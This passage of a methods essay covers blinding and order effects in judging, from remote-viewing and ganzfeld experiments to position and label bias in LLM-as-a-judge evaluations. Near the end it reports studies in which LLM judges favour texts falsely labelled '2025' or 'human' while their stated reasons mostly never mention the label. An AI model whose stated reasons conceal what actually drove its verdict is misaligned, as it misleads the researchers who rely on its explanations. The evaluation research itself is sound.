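Real subjects would avoid earlier targets less thoroughly, and the benefit falls quickly as avoidance weakens. Suppose that in a series of nine only the last three transcripts rule out all the earlier targets, and the judge picks at random among the pairings that remain. The expected score is four, made up of three certain matches and one expected by chance among the other six. If each transcript rules out only the target immediately before it, the expected score is 1.11.

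Editing can't remove this leak. An editor can delete the remark "this isn't like the tower we saw yesterday", but if a subject doesn't mention towers at all, the editor could hide the omission only by adding a false description. The experimenter in the room may also contribute to the leak, for instance by not asking about tall buildings the day after a visit to one.

John Palmer, a parapsychologist whose review the committee discusses, thought the bias was probably small. He argued that the pool of possible sites was large and contained enough similar sites that a subject who had visited one church couldn't assume the next target would be something else. The committee replied that the size of the pool is irrelevant and that every site has some combination of features that distinguishes it from the others in the series, since otherwise nobody could match a transcript to it.

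The committee is right about the size of the pool, because the judge sees only the places that were used. Returning each card to the pool after use wouldn't have helped much. Nine draws from 100 cards are all different 69% of the time, and the judge would then still have a list of nine different places. Redundancy is a better argument, since it gives the subject less reason to avoid churches. But people may still avoid repeating themselves out of habit, or to make the judge's job easier.

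The committee went further and called it "highly plausible" that judges could match every transcript correctly in this way. That seems too strong without a measurement of how much subjects avoid describing earlier targets, since judges would gain little if subjects remembered only the last few. Avoidance also can't explain why Price named Hoover Tower in the session where it was the target. But the argument does show that the SRI design can't distinguish an accurate description from one that merely avoids earlier targets.

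Kennedy returned to the problem decades later in the Psi Encyclopedia's *Free-Response Methods*. He recommends a separate set of targets for each trial, or independent draws if a set must be reused. With four pictures and independent draws, yesterday's picture has the same one-in-four chance of being today's target as any other, so avoiding it gives the judge no advantage. Withholding feedback also works, as long as the researcher who sits with the participant doesn't know the earlier targets. If a participant does several trials with feedback and someone else judges them, Kennedy suggests judging in the original order and fixing each verdict before the next trial, so that the judge has already decided on the fourth trial before reading any remark about its target in the fifth response.

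Researchers still use the old design. Kennedy cites a 2025 case study by Mossbridge and colleagues of a man who might have been dreaming about future events. The study used AI scoring. The man saw the correct target after each trial, and someone else judged the responses later. He said he worried that some of his responses were too similar to earlier targets, which would make them hard to judge. This doesn't prove that he avoided those targets, but it shows that a participant can have a motive to do so, as the argument requires. An AI judge would not solve the problem, because the information is in the responses.

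### Predictable sequences

Feedback can also reveal what is coming next. This is a known risk in clinical trials, where a doctor who can guess the next treatment may, perhaps unconsciously, hold back a very sick patient until a more promising treatment is due. The James Lind Library's *Randomization for concealment* stresses that random allocation isn't enough by itself. The doctor must neither know the next treatment nor have a successful "guessing strategy" for predicting it.

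*Design for the Control of Selection Bias* (Blackwell and Hodges, 1957) treats selection bias as a guessing game in which an experimenter tries to predict each treatment and learns afterwards whether the prediction was right. A design allows more bias when the best guessing strategy can get more predictions right.

Many trials allocate treatments in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. A block of four might contain two A's and two B's in random order. If staff know the block length and discover each patient's treatment, perhaps from its side effects, they can predict upcoming assignments by always guessing whichever treatment has more places left in the block.

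| Patient in the block | Chance of a correct guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | Two of each treatment remain |
| Second | 2/3 | Two of the three remaining places belong to the other treatment |
| Third | 2/3 | Either the guess is even (2 times in 3) or only one treatment is left (1 time in 3) |
| Fourth | 1 | Only one place remains |

The expected number of correct guesses in a block of four is 1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2.83, compared with 2 from guessing at random. In a trial of 100 patients, the same strategy gives an expected 71 correct guesses with blocks of four, 75 with blocks of two, and 56 if the whole trial is one block with 50 patients on each treatment. Tossing a fair coin for each patient reduces the number to 50, but the groups may then differ in size.

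Making up for this inequality takes fairly few extra patients. If the researchers keep tossing until each group has at least *n* patients, Blackwell and Hodges estimate that they will need roughly 1.13√*n* extra patients on average, or about eight for groups of 50.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge who labels transcripts. Suppose a researcher tells the judge that 10 of 20 transcripts contain a lie, and shows the correct label after each verdict. By counting the labels, the judge can expect to get 12.3 verdicts right without reading the transcripts. If the researcher withholds the labels until the end, the expected number is 10.

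People may also pick up patterns that the researcher didn't intend. *Research in Parapsychology 1978* (Roll, 1979) contains both sides of a dispute about an experiment by Tart. He asked ten people to guess digits from 0 to 9 and showed them the correct digit after each guess. Lila Gatlin found small biases in the target sequences and claimed that the subjects had matched them in their guesses. She estimated that three of the successful subjects needed only 22% to 24% accuracy in gauging the frequencies of three-digit runs to achieve their scores.

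Tart replied that the subjects' guesses didn't fit this explanation. Only one of the ten subjects favoured the digits that were most common in that person's target sequence, and none favoured the most common pairs. A strong effect remained when he removed the trials involving the most biased digits and pairs. He also reported that a computer program written to exploit the biases achieved less than a third of the subjects' success. These checks are evidence against the idea that people simply learned which digits or pairs were common, but they don't directly address runs of three, which were the centre of Gatlin's claim. Tart could have avoided most of the argument by withholding the feedback, but then he couldn't have tested whether feedback improves ESP.

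### A faulty target draw in Cambridge

A sound design still depends on how it is carried out. In *A Report of a Visit to Carl Sargent's Laboratory*, Blackmore (1987) describes eight days she spent observing telepathy experiments at the University of Cambridge in November 1979. She wanted to know why Sargent was getting excellent results from a procedure similar to one that had failed for her.

The procedure is called the ganzfeld, German for "whole field". The subject lay under a red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise playing through headphones. In a different building, an agent looked at a target picture and tried to transmit it. The subject then ranked four pictures, including a duplicate of the target. There were 27 sets of four, so this was essentially the separate-pool design. Blackmore watched 12 sessions at the laboratory. The subject ranked the target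 first in six of them, twice as many as expected by chance. She thought the design ruled out ordinary leakage very well as long as everyone followed it.

The weak point was the way the target was drawn. A pile of 20 sealed, unmarked envelopes lay on a desk, five for each of the letters A to D. Before a session, the agent used random number tables to pick an envelope, and its letter determined which of the four pictures became the target. Afterwards the experimenter replaced the used envelope with another of the same letter from one of four drawers.

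Blackmore started counting the envelopes in the drawers and later opened the pile with Trevor Harley, one of Sargent's colleagues. The 19 envelopes then in the pile should have included four A's and five of each other letter. Instead, they found five A's, six B's, four C's and four D's. Two mistaken replacements could explain this. The drawer for A's also contained two D's, but that error would have left too few A's and too many D's in the pile, the opposite of what they found. Harley and Blackmore found five more envelopes elsewhere in the room: a C, a D and a stack of three A's.

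A surplus this small couldn't by itself have produced Sargent's results. Someone who knew about the six B's and always favoured B would be right 32% of the time, compared with 26% with a correct pile. Sargent calculated a maximum effect of 3% and pointed out that his average hit rate was about 45%. Blackmore agreed that an accidental bias couldn't account for the success, but she also considered whether someone was choosing the targets deliberately, with the irregular pile as a by-product.

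Blackmore's suspicion rested mainly on the ninth session. Harley, the agent, had asked Sargent to get things ready, and Sargent had done the draw himself. By the time of the session, an extra B had disappeared from the drawers. Sargent then came into the judging, where Blackmore and the student experimenter both thought he pushed the subject towards picture B. The student added up the marks incorrectly in B's favour, and B was the target.

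Sargent denied any deliberate interference. He said he had removed a B because it was bent and recognisable, replacement mistakes had biased the pile, and the spare envelopes came from an earlier experiment. He also denied pushing the subject and said he hadn't known which picture was the target. Harley had previously thought it unlikely that the envelopes came from an earlier experiment, but he now remembered hearing about the bent one. Blackmore considered the evidence inconclusive. Sargent and Harley both published replies in the same issue of the journal.

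The missing data make the case hard to resolve. Sargent refused to release his raw data, and the Parapsychological Association later reprimanded him for failing to respond to its request within a reasonable time. Harley said that pictures in the sets had occasionally changed without any record, so nobody could check whether the most popular pictures had been targets too often.

Whichever explanation is correct, the person who drew the target should not have entered the judging room. A computer can now make every draw before the study begins and save the results with the time and the contents of each pool. Someone with no other role in the study should keep that file until the verdicts are final.

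### Setting the order for people and LLM judges

If a study has to use closed-set matching, the researcher should shuffle the transcripts and the targets separately. Programmers often give a random number generator a starting number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the result. But restarting the generator with the same seed before shuffling each list will usually reorder both lists in the same way, so the first transcript will still belong with the first target.

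The researcher should check how many pairs remain in the same position. Two independent shuffles leave one on average, and with nine items there is an 8% chance of three or more. If all nine remain, there is almost certainly an error. But the researcher shouldn't keep shuffling until no pairs line up, because a judge who knew this rule could exclude one target for every transcript.

Order also matters when a judge grades each answer independently, with nothing to match. Suppose a judge becomes gradually stricter while marking 100 answers and takes off one point more at the end than at the beginning. If 50 answers from chatbot A come before 50 equally good answers from chatbot B, A gains an advantage of about half a point. Shuffling the answers removes this advantage on average, but a typical shuffle still leaves a difference of about 0.06 points, which can favour either chatbot.

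With an LLM judge, the researcher can prevent this drift altogether by sending each answer in a fresh context, with no memory of previous requests, so that the judge has no other answers to draw on. The context is the text a model has available when it produces a response. If the researcher instead puts all 100 answers in one prompt, the judge may compare each answer with its neighbours, adjust its standard as it goes along or try to give a certain number of high marks. For a comparison, each context would hold one pair of answers.

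Judging each answer in a fresh context costs more because the instructions have to be sent every time. With 500 words of instructions and 100 answers of 300 words each, the judge reads 30,500 words in a single prompt but 80,000 words, about 2.6 times as many, in separate prompts. The extra expense is often reasonable because the separate verdicts can't influence each other. If the budget only allows batches, the researcher can mix answers from different systems within each batch and repeat the grading in a new random order to see how much the marks change.

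A judge that sees only one answer may apply a less consistent standard. The researcher can include the same few marked examples in every prompt to show what a good or bad answer looks like. These examples should come from outside the study, since marked answers from the same chatbots could teach the judge to recognise those chatbots' styles.

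## Placing the answers the judge compares

Even with a fresh context for each comparison, the researcher has to decide which answer goes first. Balancing the order keeps position bias from favouring either system, but the choice between balancing and remedies that need more resources depends on how strong the bias is.

### What a swap test measures

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, the second time in reverse order. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks the first answer shown both times, each answer has been chosen once, either because of the order or because the verdicts vary at random.

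*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether judges could pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 59.8% of the pairs. By subtraction, it was right in only one order for 35.1% and in neither for 5.1%.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
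|---|---|
| Correct proof both times | 59.8% |
| Incorrect proof both times | 5.1% |
| First proof both times | 25.2% |
| Second proof both times | 9.9% |

Researchers summarise such a table in several ways:

- The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, here 25.2 + 9.9 = 35.1%.
- Inconsistent-pair primacy, a measure in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), is the share of those inconsistent pairs on which the judge chose the first answer. Here it is 25.2 ÷ 35.1, or 72%, and an even split would be 50%.
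- The net lean is how far the first place's share of all verdicts departs from half. Opus 4.5 chose the first proof in 57.65% of its verdicts, a lean of 7.65 points.

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a judge who tosses a coin is inconsistent half the time but has no net lean. If random variation sends equal numbers of pairs each way, it could account for 9.9% of the pairs in each of the last two rows, and only the order can explain the remaining 15.3%. Repeating some comparisons in the same order would measure the random variation directly.

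The calculation is just as easy when the judge gives a score. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares AI coding agents, splits the two results into a difference between the agents and a remainder due to order. If *s*(A, B) is the score with A listed first, and a positive score favours the agent listed first, then

difference = [*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)] ÷ 2

order effect = [*s*(A, B) + *s*(B, A)] ÷ 2.

Suppose A beats B by 3 points when A is listed first and by 1 point when B is listed first. Then A is better by 2 points, and being listed first adds 1 point.

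### Results for recent judges

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of clearly different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six, so the answers were much closer in quality. The table shows inconsistency rates for some of the judges. A pair counts as inconsistent if the judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, including when it called a tie in only one order.

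| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the abstract, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fail on "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases, but the detailed results support that only for Gemini. The human figures come from 20 students and a sample of 50 questions. A different student judged each order, so the figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Even so, the students had a lower inconsistency rate on the hard set than ten of the 13 models.

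The gap between the two sets is what one would expect if order matters mainly when the answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters*, which tested smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models on texts that people had already ranked, also found position bias mostly between texts near each other in the ranking. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight LLM judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. The most stable judge failed the swap test on 24% of its decisions, and the average was 31%.

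Stronger models look much better on net lean. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a net lean of 0.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8, compared with 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5.4 did not get below 5 points, contrary to the study's prediction. Order may still affect Opus 4.6's judgments, because a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can have almost no net lean.

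The same model can also behave very differently in another study. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked three LLM judges to compare pairs of news summaries from a set of 1,000, in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. This is a lean of roughly 40 points, compared with 4.1 for the same model in *Reliability without Validity*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary in 68 of these and the first in 38.

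The prompt may explain part of the discrepancy for Haiku. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output a single letter, with no reasoning first, and summaries of the same article can be hard to tell apart. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't assume that the position bias another paper reports for a model will apply to a new prompt and new material.

Even the direction of the position bias is uncertain for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues found that it favoured the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that it favoured the first answer. Yagubyan ran 29 questions 50 times each, and answer "A" won the majority of runs on 21 questions. The reported figure of 72% is this share of questions, not the share of all verdicts that went to the first answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the corresponding result was 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with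 chance.

A more serious problem with the 72% is that it's unclear what A means. Yagubyan describes A as the answer presented first, but also says that he randomised the order in every run and that A was the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. If A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the random order should have cancelled any position bias, so the judge preferred those answers for some other reason. Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have favoured its own writing. If A means the answer presented first, the judge's own answers were in that position only about half the time, so self-preference can't explain the result. The figure is therefore weak evidence of position bias until someone checks what A meant in the data.

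Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reaches the most optimistic conclusion, that position bias is now negligible. He gave five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 50 pairs of identical answers. The shares choosing the first and second answers never differed by more than 4 percentage points. But the judges could declare a tie, the obvious verdict on identical answers, so the test may miss position bias that appears when the answers differ.

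*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) shows why this test can miss a bias. The judges that took it called every pair of identical plain answers a tie, yet order affected verdicts when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't. The gap between the two orders was only 2.7 points for GPT-5.5, which did not take the identical-answer test, and larger for the Claude and DeepSeek judges. The paper concludes that the citations brought out the order effect, but any difference between the answers might have done so. Testing pairs of different but equally good plain answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

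### Order effects in a music competition

Order also affects human judges, even experts with strong reasons to be fair. *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) examines the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, where finalists perform on different evenings in an order drawn at random. The order should therefore not be systematically related to talent, but it helped predict the final ranking, and pianists who played early tended to do worse.

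Nobody could run a swap test on the jury, since each finalist plays only once in the final. Ginsburgh and van Ours could still measure the bias because the order was drawn at random, which let them compare early and late performers across many years. A random draw gives every finalist the same chance of a good slot, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage for the pianist who draws the first evening, so a single small competition can still end up favouring someone.

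### A model of the position effect

A simple model separates the quality of the answers from the effect of their position. Let *d* be how much better the first answer is than the second, as the judge sees it, and let *b* be the advantage of coming first. The model is

log[P(first) ÷ P(second)] = *d* + *b*,

where P(first) is the probability that the judge chooses the first answer and the logarithm is natural. A positive *b* favours the first place and a negative *b* the second.

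Take two equally good systems, X and Y, and a judge who picks the first answer 72% of the time. Since *d* is 0, *b* is log(0.72 ÷ 0.28), or 0.94. If X comes first in a share *p* of the pairs, it wins

0.72*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*).

X therefore wins 72% of the pairs if it always comes first, 54.4% if it comes first in 60% of them, and 50% if the order is balanced. The 54.4% is the most likely to mislead because it looks like a modest, believable advantage. Judging more pairs won't remove the bias if the imbalance remains. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is only 1.6 points, so the false advantage would be statistically significant.

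The model also explains why verdicts on close pairs are unstable. With *b* at 0.94, two independent verdicts on equal answers disagree about 60% of the time. If one answer is much better, with a difference of 3 on the log-odds scale, they disagree only 13% of the time. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, but it rarely outweighs a large difference in quality.

A single order cannot separate *d* from *b*, because every verdict depends on their sum. Zhang and colleagues prove this and show that judging both orders solves the problem. They estimate a position parameter, half the size of *b*, at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Doubling these estimates in the model above implies that, ties aside, Haiku would choose the second of two equal summaries 99% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 76%.

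Those percentages are rougher than they look. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated judge with a true value of 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40, which is in the right direction but 30% too low.

### What each remedy does to the score

Suppose X is now slightly better than Y, so that a judge with no position bias would choose X 62.2% of the time (a difference of 0.5 in the model). The next table gives X's expected score with the same biased judge, assuming the two verdicts on a pair are independent.

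| Method | Equal systems | X slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 72% | 80.9% |
| X always second | 28% | 39.1% |
| Each system first in half the pairs | 50% | 60.0% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs worth half a win | 50% | 60.0% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs dropped | 50% | 73.1% |
| Both orders, with statistical correction | 50% | 62.2% |

Balancing the order is fair to both systems but doesn't recover the full 62.2%. This is usually acceptable if the aim is to find out which system is better, but it matters more if the aim is to report how much better it is.

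Tossing a coin for each pair gives the same expected score as exact balance, but the score varies more. In a study of 100 pairs, coin tosses will put X first at least 60 times about 3% of the time, which raises X's expected score to at least the 54.4% in the example. A researcher can avoid this by choosing exactly 50 pairs at random and putting X first in those. For two equal systems, exact balance reduces the standard deviation of X's score from 5 wins to 4.5.

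Judging every pair in both orders guarantees balance and measures the bias, but it doubles the cost. If new questions are plentiful, the same money may be better spent on judging 200 different pairs once each, with the order balanced across the set, than on judging 100 pairs twice. Both plans cancel the position effect on average, and the larger set represents the range of questions better. Judging a random subset in both orders can still measure the bias. A researcher who needs a dependable verdict on each pair, for example to choose training data, has to judge every pair in both orders.

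Many studies count inconsistent verdicts as ties. In the example with two equal systems, the judge chooses the answer shown first in both orders with probability 0.72² = 0.518, and the answer shown second in both orders with probability 0.28² = 0.078. About 60% of the pairs therefore become ties, and each system wins about 20%. These figures assume that the two verdicts on a pair are independent. A judge who always gives the same verdict on the same prompt could have the same overall preference for the first answer with as few as 44% of pairs inconsistent.

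*WARP* (2026), a study of AI-generated answers meant to reflect public opinion, used this rule and reported tie rates of 46% for Claude Sonnet 4, 48% and 61% for Mistral Large 3, and 63% and 71% for DeepSeek v3.2, with the last two models' rates depending on the setting. A reader who sees only "71% ties" might conclude that the answers were equally good, when the judge may have been following the order. Studies should report ties produced by this rule separately from ties the judge declared.

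The rule can still improve individual verdicts. In Soumik's tests, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Combining swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Flash.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs is riskier because it exaggerates the difference between the systems, even though keeping only verdicts that survive the swap looks cautious. In the model, X's odds of winning both times are *e*^(*d* + *b*) × *e*^(*d* − *b*) = *e*^(2*d*) relative to Y's, where *d* is X's advantage. Requiring two wins cancels the position term but doubles the quality term, so a system that should win 62.2% of comparisons appears to win 73.1%.

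A statistical correction starts from the win rate in each order. X wins 80.9% of the time when first and 39.1% when second, and the log-odds of these are 1.44 and −0.44. Their average, 0.5, is the quality difference, and half the gap between them, 0.94, is the position term. A quality difference of 0.5 converts back to a win rate of 62.2%. This shortcut works if the pairs are similar in difficulty. If some pairs are easy and others hard, the researcher needs a model with a separate quality term for each pair, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. It would be sensible to also publish the uncorrected balanced score, which doesn't depend on the model being right.

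### Three or more answers, and the order of a scoring guide

When the judge sees more than two answers at once, a single swap isn't enough. Three answers have six possible orders, and five have 120. Rotation needs fewer orders. With three answers, ABC, BCA and CAB put each answer in every place once. But B is the only answer that ever comes right after A, so a judge who compares each answer with the one before it will compare B only with A. Adding the reversed orders CBA, ACB and BAC fixes this. The same method needs ten orders for five answers.

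Alternatively, the researcher can have the judge compare every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 20 verdicts for five answers and 30 for six. The number of verdicts rises quickly, but the judge compares only two texts at a time.

Grading a single answer avoids the choice of which answer goes first, but the score descriptions in the scoring guide, or rubric, still have an order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) used rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5, and rotated the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six judges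 in the study were open-weight models.

When a prompt asked for separate marks for qualities such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average mark, by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A fixed order could be fair to two systems if it affected both equally, but it might change which one wins if their strengths differ.

Using several different orders mattered more than balancing them perfectly. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten random ones and found no clear difference in agreement with human marks in 10 of 12 tests. For the judges that benefited from multiple orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Running the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, because a nearly deterministic judge mostly gives the same result each time.

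### Telling the judge to ignore the order

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge that order should not influence its evaluation, along with swapping the answers' order and asking for a detailed rationale.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on rubrics. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores barely reduced the bias, leaving it at 0.99 times its original strength. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 0.92 times. Of the five changes they tried, showing the judges two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, worked best and reduced the bias to 0.66 times.

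These results are about the order of scores, and an instruction might work better when a judge compares two answers. The researcher can run the same swap test with and without the instruction to see whether the lean and the inconsistency rate fall. Until such a test succeeds, there is little reason to rely on the instruction, and it is no substitute for balancing the order.

### When the position reveals the correct answer

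The position effects described so far bias the judge's verdict without revealing the answer key. In a multiple-choice test, position can also reveal the key if the correct option appears in some places more often than in others.

Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel (2003) found in *Guess Where* that test writers tend to hide the correct answer in the middle, and that test takers tend to look for it there. If B and C were each correct three times as often as A or D on a four-option test, someone who always answered B without reading the questions would score 37.5% instead of 25%.

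Test writers often make each letter the correct answer equally often, but exact balance helps students guess answers they don't know. Suppose a 20-question test has A, B, C and D correct five times each. A student who knows 15 of the answers can count how often each letter has been correct, then give the least-used letter for all five remaining questions. On average, this gets 2.3 of them right, compared with 1.25 from guessing at random. Choosing the position of each correct answer independently at random removes the advantage, although some letters will then be correct more often than others.

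An LLM that answers each question in a fresh context can't keep such a count. It can still benefit from a lopsided key if it tends to choose a particular letter, or if the prompt includes solved examples whose answers are all in the same position.

The most extreme case is a dataset that always stores the correct answer first. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, does this in the file for its single-answer multiple-choice task. The order is harmless under the standard scoring method, which separately calculates the probability the model assigns to each option. But if a researcher prints the options in file order with letters beside them, a model that always answers A will score 100%.

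Files of paired answers can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues compared summaries from 16 systems and always listed the lower-numbered system first, as A. They judged both orders, so this did not bias their results. If they had used only the original order, system 1 would have come first in all its comparisons and system 16 in none. With 16 equally good systems and the judge from the earlier example, system 1 would win 72% of its comparisons and system 16 would win 28%, and the ranking would reproduce the numbering in the file.

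Soumik had a similar problem when he measured whether judges prefer formatted text to plain prose. He originally put the formatted answer first in every pair, so a preference for formatting looked the same as a preference for the first answer. He later added pairs in the opposite order and averaged the results.

### Shuffling the answers and checking the shuffle

The program has to shuffle the answers separately for every question, and it should record each order in the key. It then has to convert each verdict back to the original labels. If it swapped the answers, a verdict of "A" means the answer originally called B. In a swap test, skipping this conversion makes a perfectly consistent judge appear to reverse its verdict on every pair. If the order is random and each pair appears once, the same mistake pulls every system's score towards 50% and can hide a real difference.

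Some options stop making sense when their order changes. "Both A and B" refers to other options by position, and "none of the above" has to come last. The researcher can rewrite these options or leave out the questions that contain them. Explanations that refer to "the first answer" can be handled the same way.

Counting positions will catch many errors. With 200 four-option questions, each position should hold the correct option about 50 times. A count outside the range from 38 to 62 is a reason to inspect the code but not to reshuffle, because about one count in 20 will fall outside that range by chance. For comparisons, positions should be counted separately for each pair of systems, since a system could appear first in half its comparisons overall but always appear first against its closest rival.

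Running the whole study with a fake judge that always picks the first option is also a useful check. This judge should score about 25% on the multiple-choice test and give each system 50% in a comparison with exactly balanced order. A second fake judge that reads the key and always picks the correct option should score 100%, which confirms that the program converts the verdicts correctly. Both checks should use the final prompts, because a later step could sort the shuffled options back into their original order.

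## Removing cues from the written record

Even after the test order and answer positions are randomised, the text can still contain cues, such as a date in a transcript or typical chatbot phrasing in an answer. Someone has to edit out these cues before the judge sees the text, and careless editing can damage the quality that the judge should be assessing.

### Kinds of cue

The table starts with the cues that are easiest to remove. Software can find most of the dates in a transcript, but it has no simple way to search for a writer's habit of ending on an encouraging note.

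| Cue | Examples | Main remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | Dates, names, remarks about other sessions | Search for listed terms, then read every item | Indirect references, such as "it's colder today" |
| Metadata | File names, ID numbers, timestamps, the delay before a reply | Copy the text into new files with random IDs and release them together | Information stored inside documents and images |
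| Form | Length, headings, an answer that breaks off | Set a common length and format before anyone writes | Differences within the permitted range |
| Style | Favourite phrases, rhythm, spelling mistakes | Paraphrase, or replace the text with a questionnaire | The writer's choice of ideas |

Explicit remarks in the Hammid transcripts revealed their order, and similar remarks in AI output can reveal its source. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) describe deleting phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's stories before any judge saw them.

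Metadata can reveal who wrote an answer, even through numbers that look meaningless. If a researcher numbers the answers as they arrive, chatbot A's may run from 1 to 100 and chatbot B's from 101 to 200. Response times can also reveal the source when a judge watches replies come in, since a chatbot may answer in seconds and a doctor the next morning. An LLM judge receives a file name only if the software puts it in the prompt, but an AI agent with access to the study's folder could read every file name in it.

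Cues from an answer's form are hard to remove afterwards. For example, an answer that stops mid-sentence may have come from a model that reached its output limit. Cutting the other answers to match would hide this cue, but it would also remove some of their content.

### Traces of use in the ganzfeld experiments

Handling during a study can leave cues on an object. In a ganzfeld experiment, the agent may hold the target picture for half an hour. If the subject then chooses between that picture and three untouched decoys, a crease or a fingerprint could reveal the target. Sargent's laboratory avoided this by showing the subject a duplicate. But Charles Honorton, a leading ganzfeld researcher, reported that only 36% of the early experiments had used duplicate sets.

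In the 1980s Honorton moved to a computer-controlled version, in which some targets were video clips. Hyman noticed that a clip's hit rate rose with the number of times it had been the target. The rate was 25%, the chance level, for clips used once, 28% for those used twice, 38% for those used three times and 52% for those used six or more times. He suggested that repeated playing might have worn the tape, so that a much-used target looked different from its decoys.

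The pattern shows that leakage was possible, not that any subject noticed a worn tape or chose a clip because of one. Hyman also had doubts about the randomisation, and a draw that happened to favour popular clips could produce the same pattern. If wear gave subjects a cue, a clip should score more hits in its later sessions than in its first, a rise that popularity alone would not be expected to produce.

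Digital copies don't show wear from handling, but a folder may show which file someone opened last. Making new copies of the target and all the decoys at the same time removes that trace.

### LLM judges with false source and date labels

Some judges might recognise the source of a text but not let it affect their judgement. Researchers can measure the effect of a source by attaching false source labels to the same text, which keeps the quality constant.

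Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, and to give a brief reason. The prompt stated either that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, or that the two came from different sources (a person, an expert, an LLM or somebody unknown). The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

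GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. The explanation labelled 2025 won 72% of the time in first place and 58% in second, or 65% overall, whereas a judge that ignored the labels would choose it 50% of the time. Gemini's shift on the explanations was 16 points. On the stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels between the two texts moved verdicts by 4 to 22 points, always towards the text labelled "human".

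Marioriyad and colleagues define the measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but their figures are net differences, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 verdicts changed. A shift of 4 points is weak evidence in any single test, because even if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in eight. Their finding that judges prefer "LLM" to "unknown" is tentative because it rests on four shifts of 4 or 5 points, although all four are in the same direction.

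A judge might have some excuse for using the date of a scientific explanation, since one from 1950 could be outdated. But the judge had the full text to check, and the excuse is much weaker for a short story.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how far five of the judges shifted towards the 2025 label and how often their written reasons mentioned the date.

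| Judge | Shift, explanations | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, stories | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. The GPT-4o figures are identical to those in the first study, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction.

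### Why the judge's reasons are a poor check

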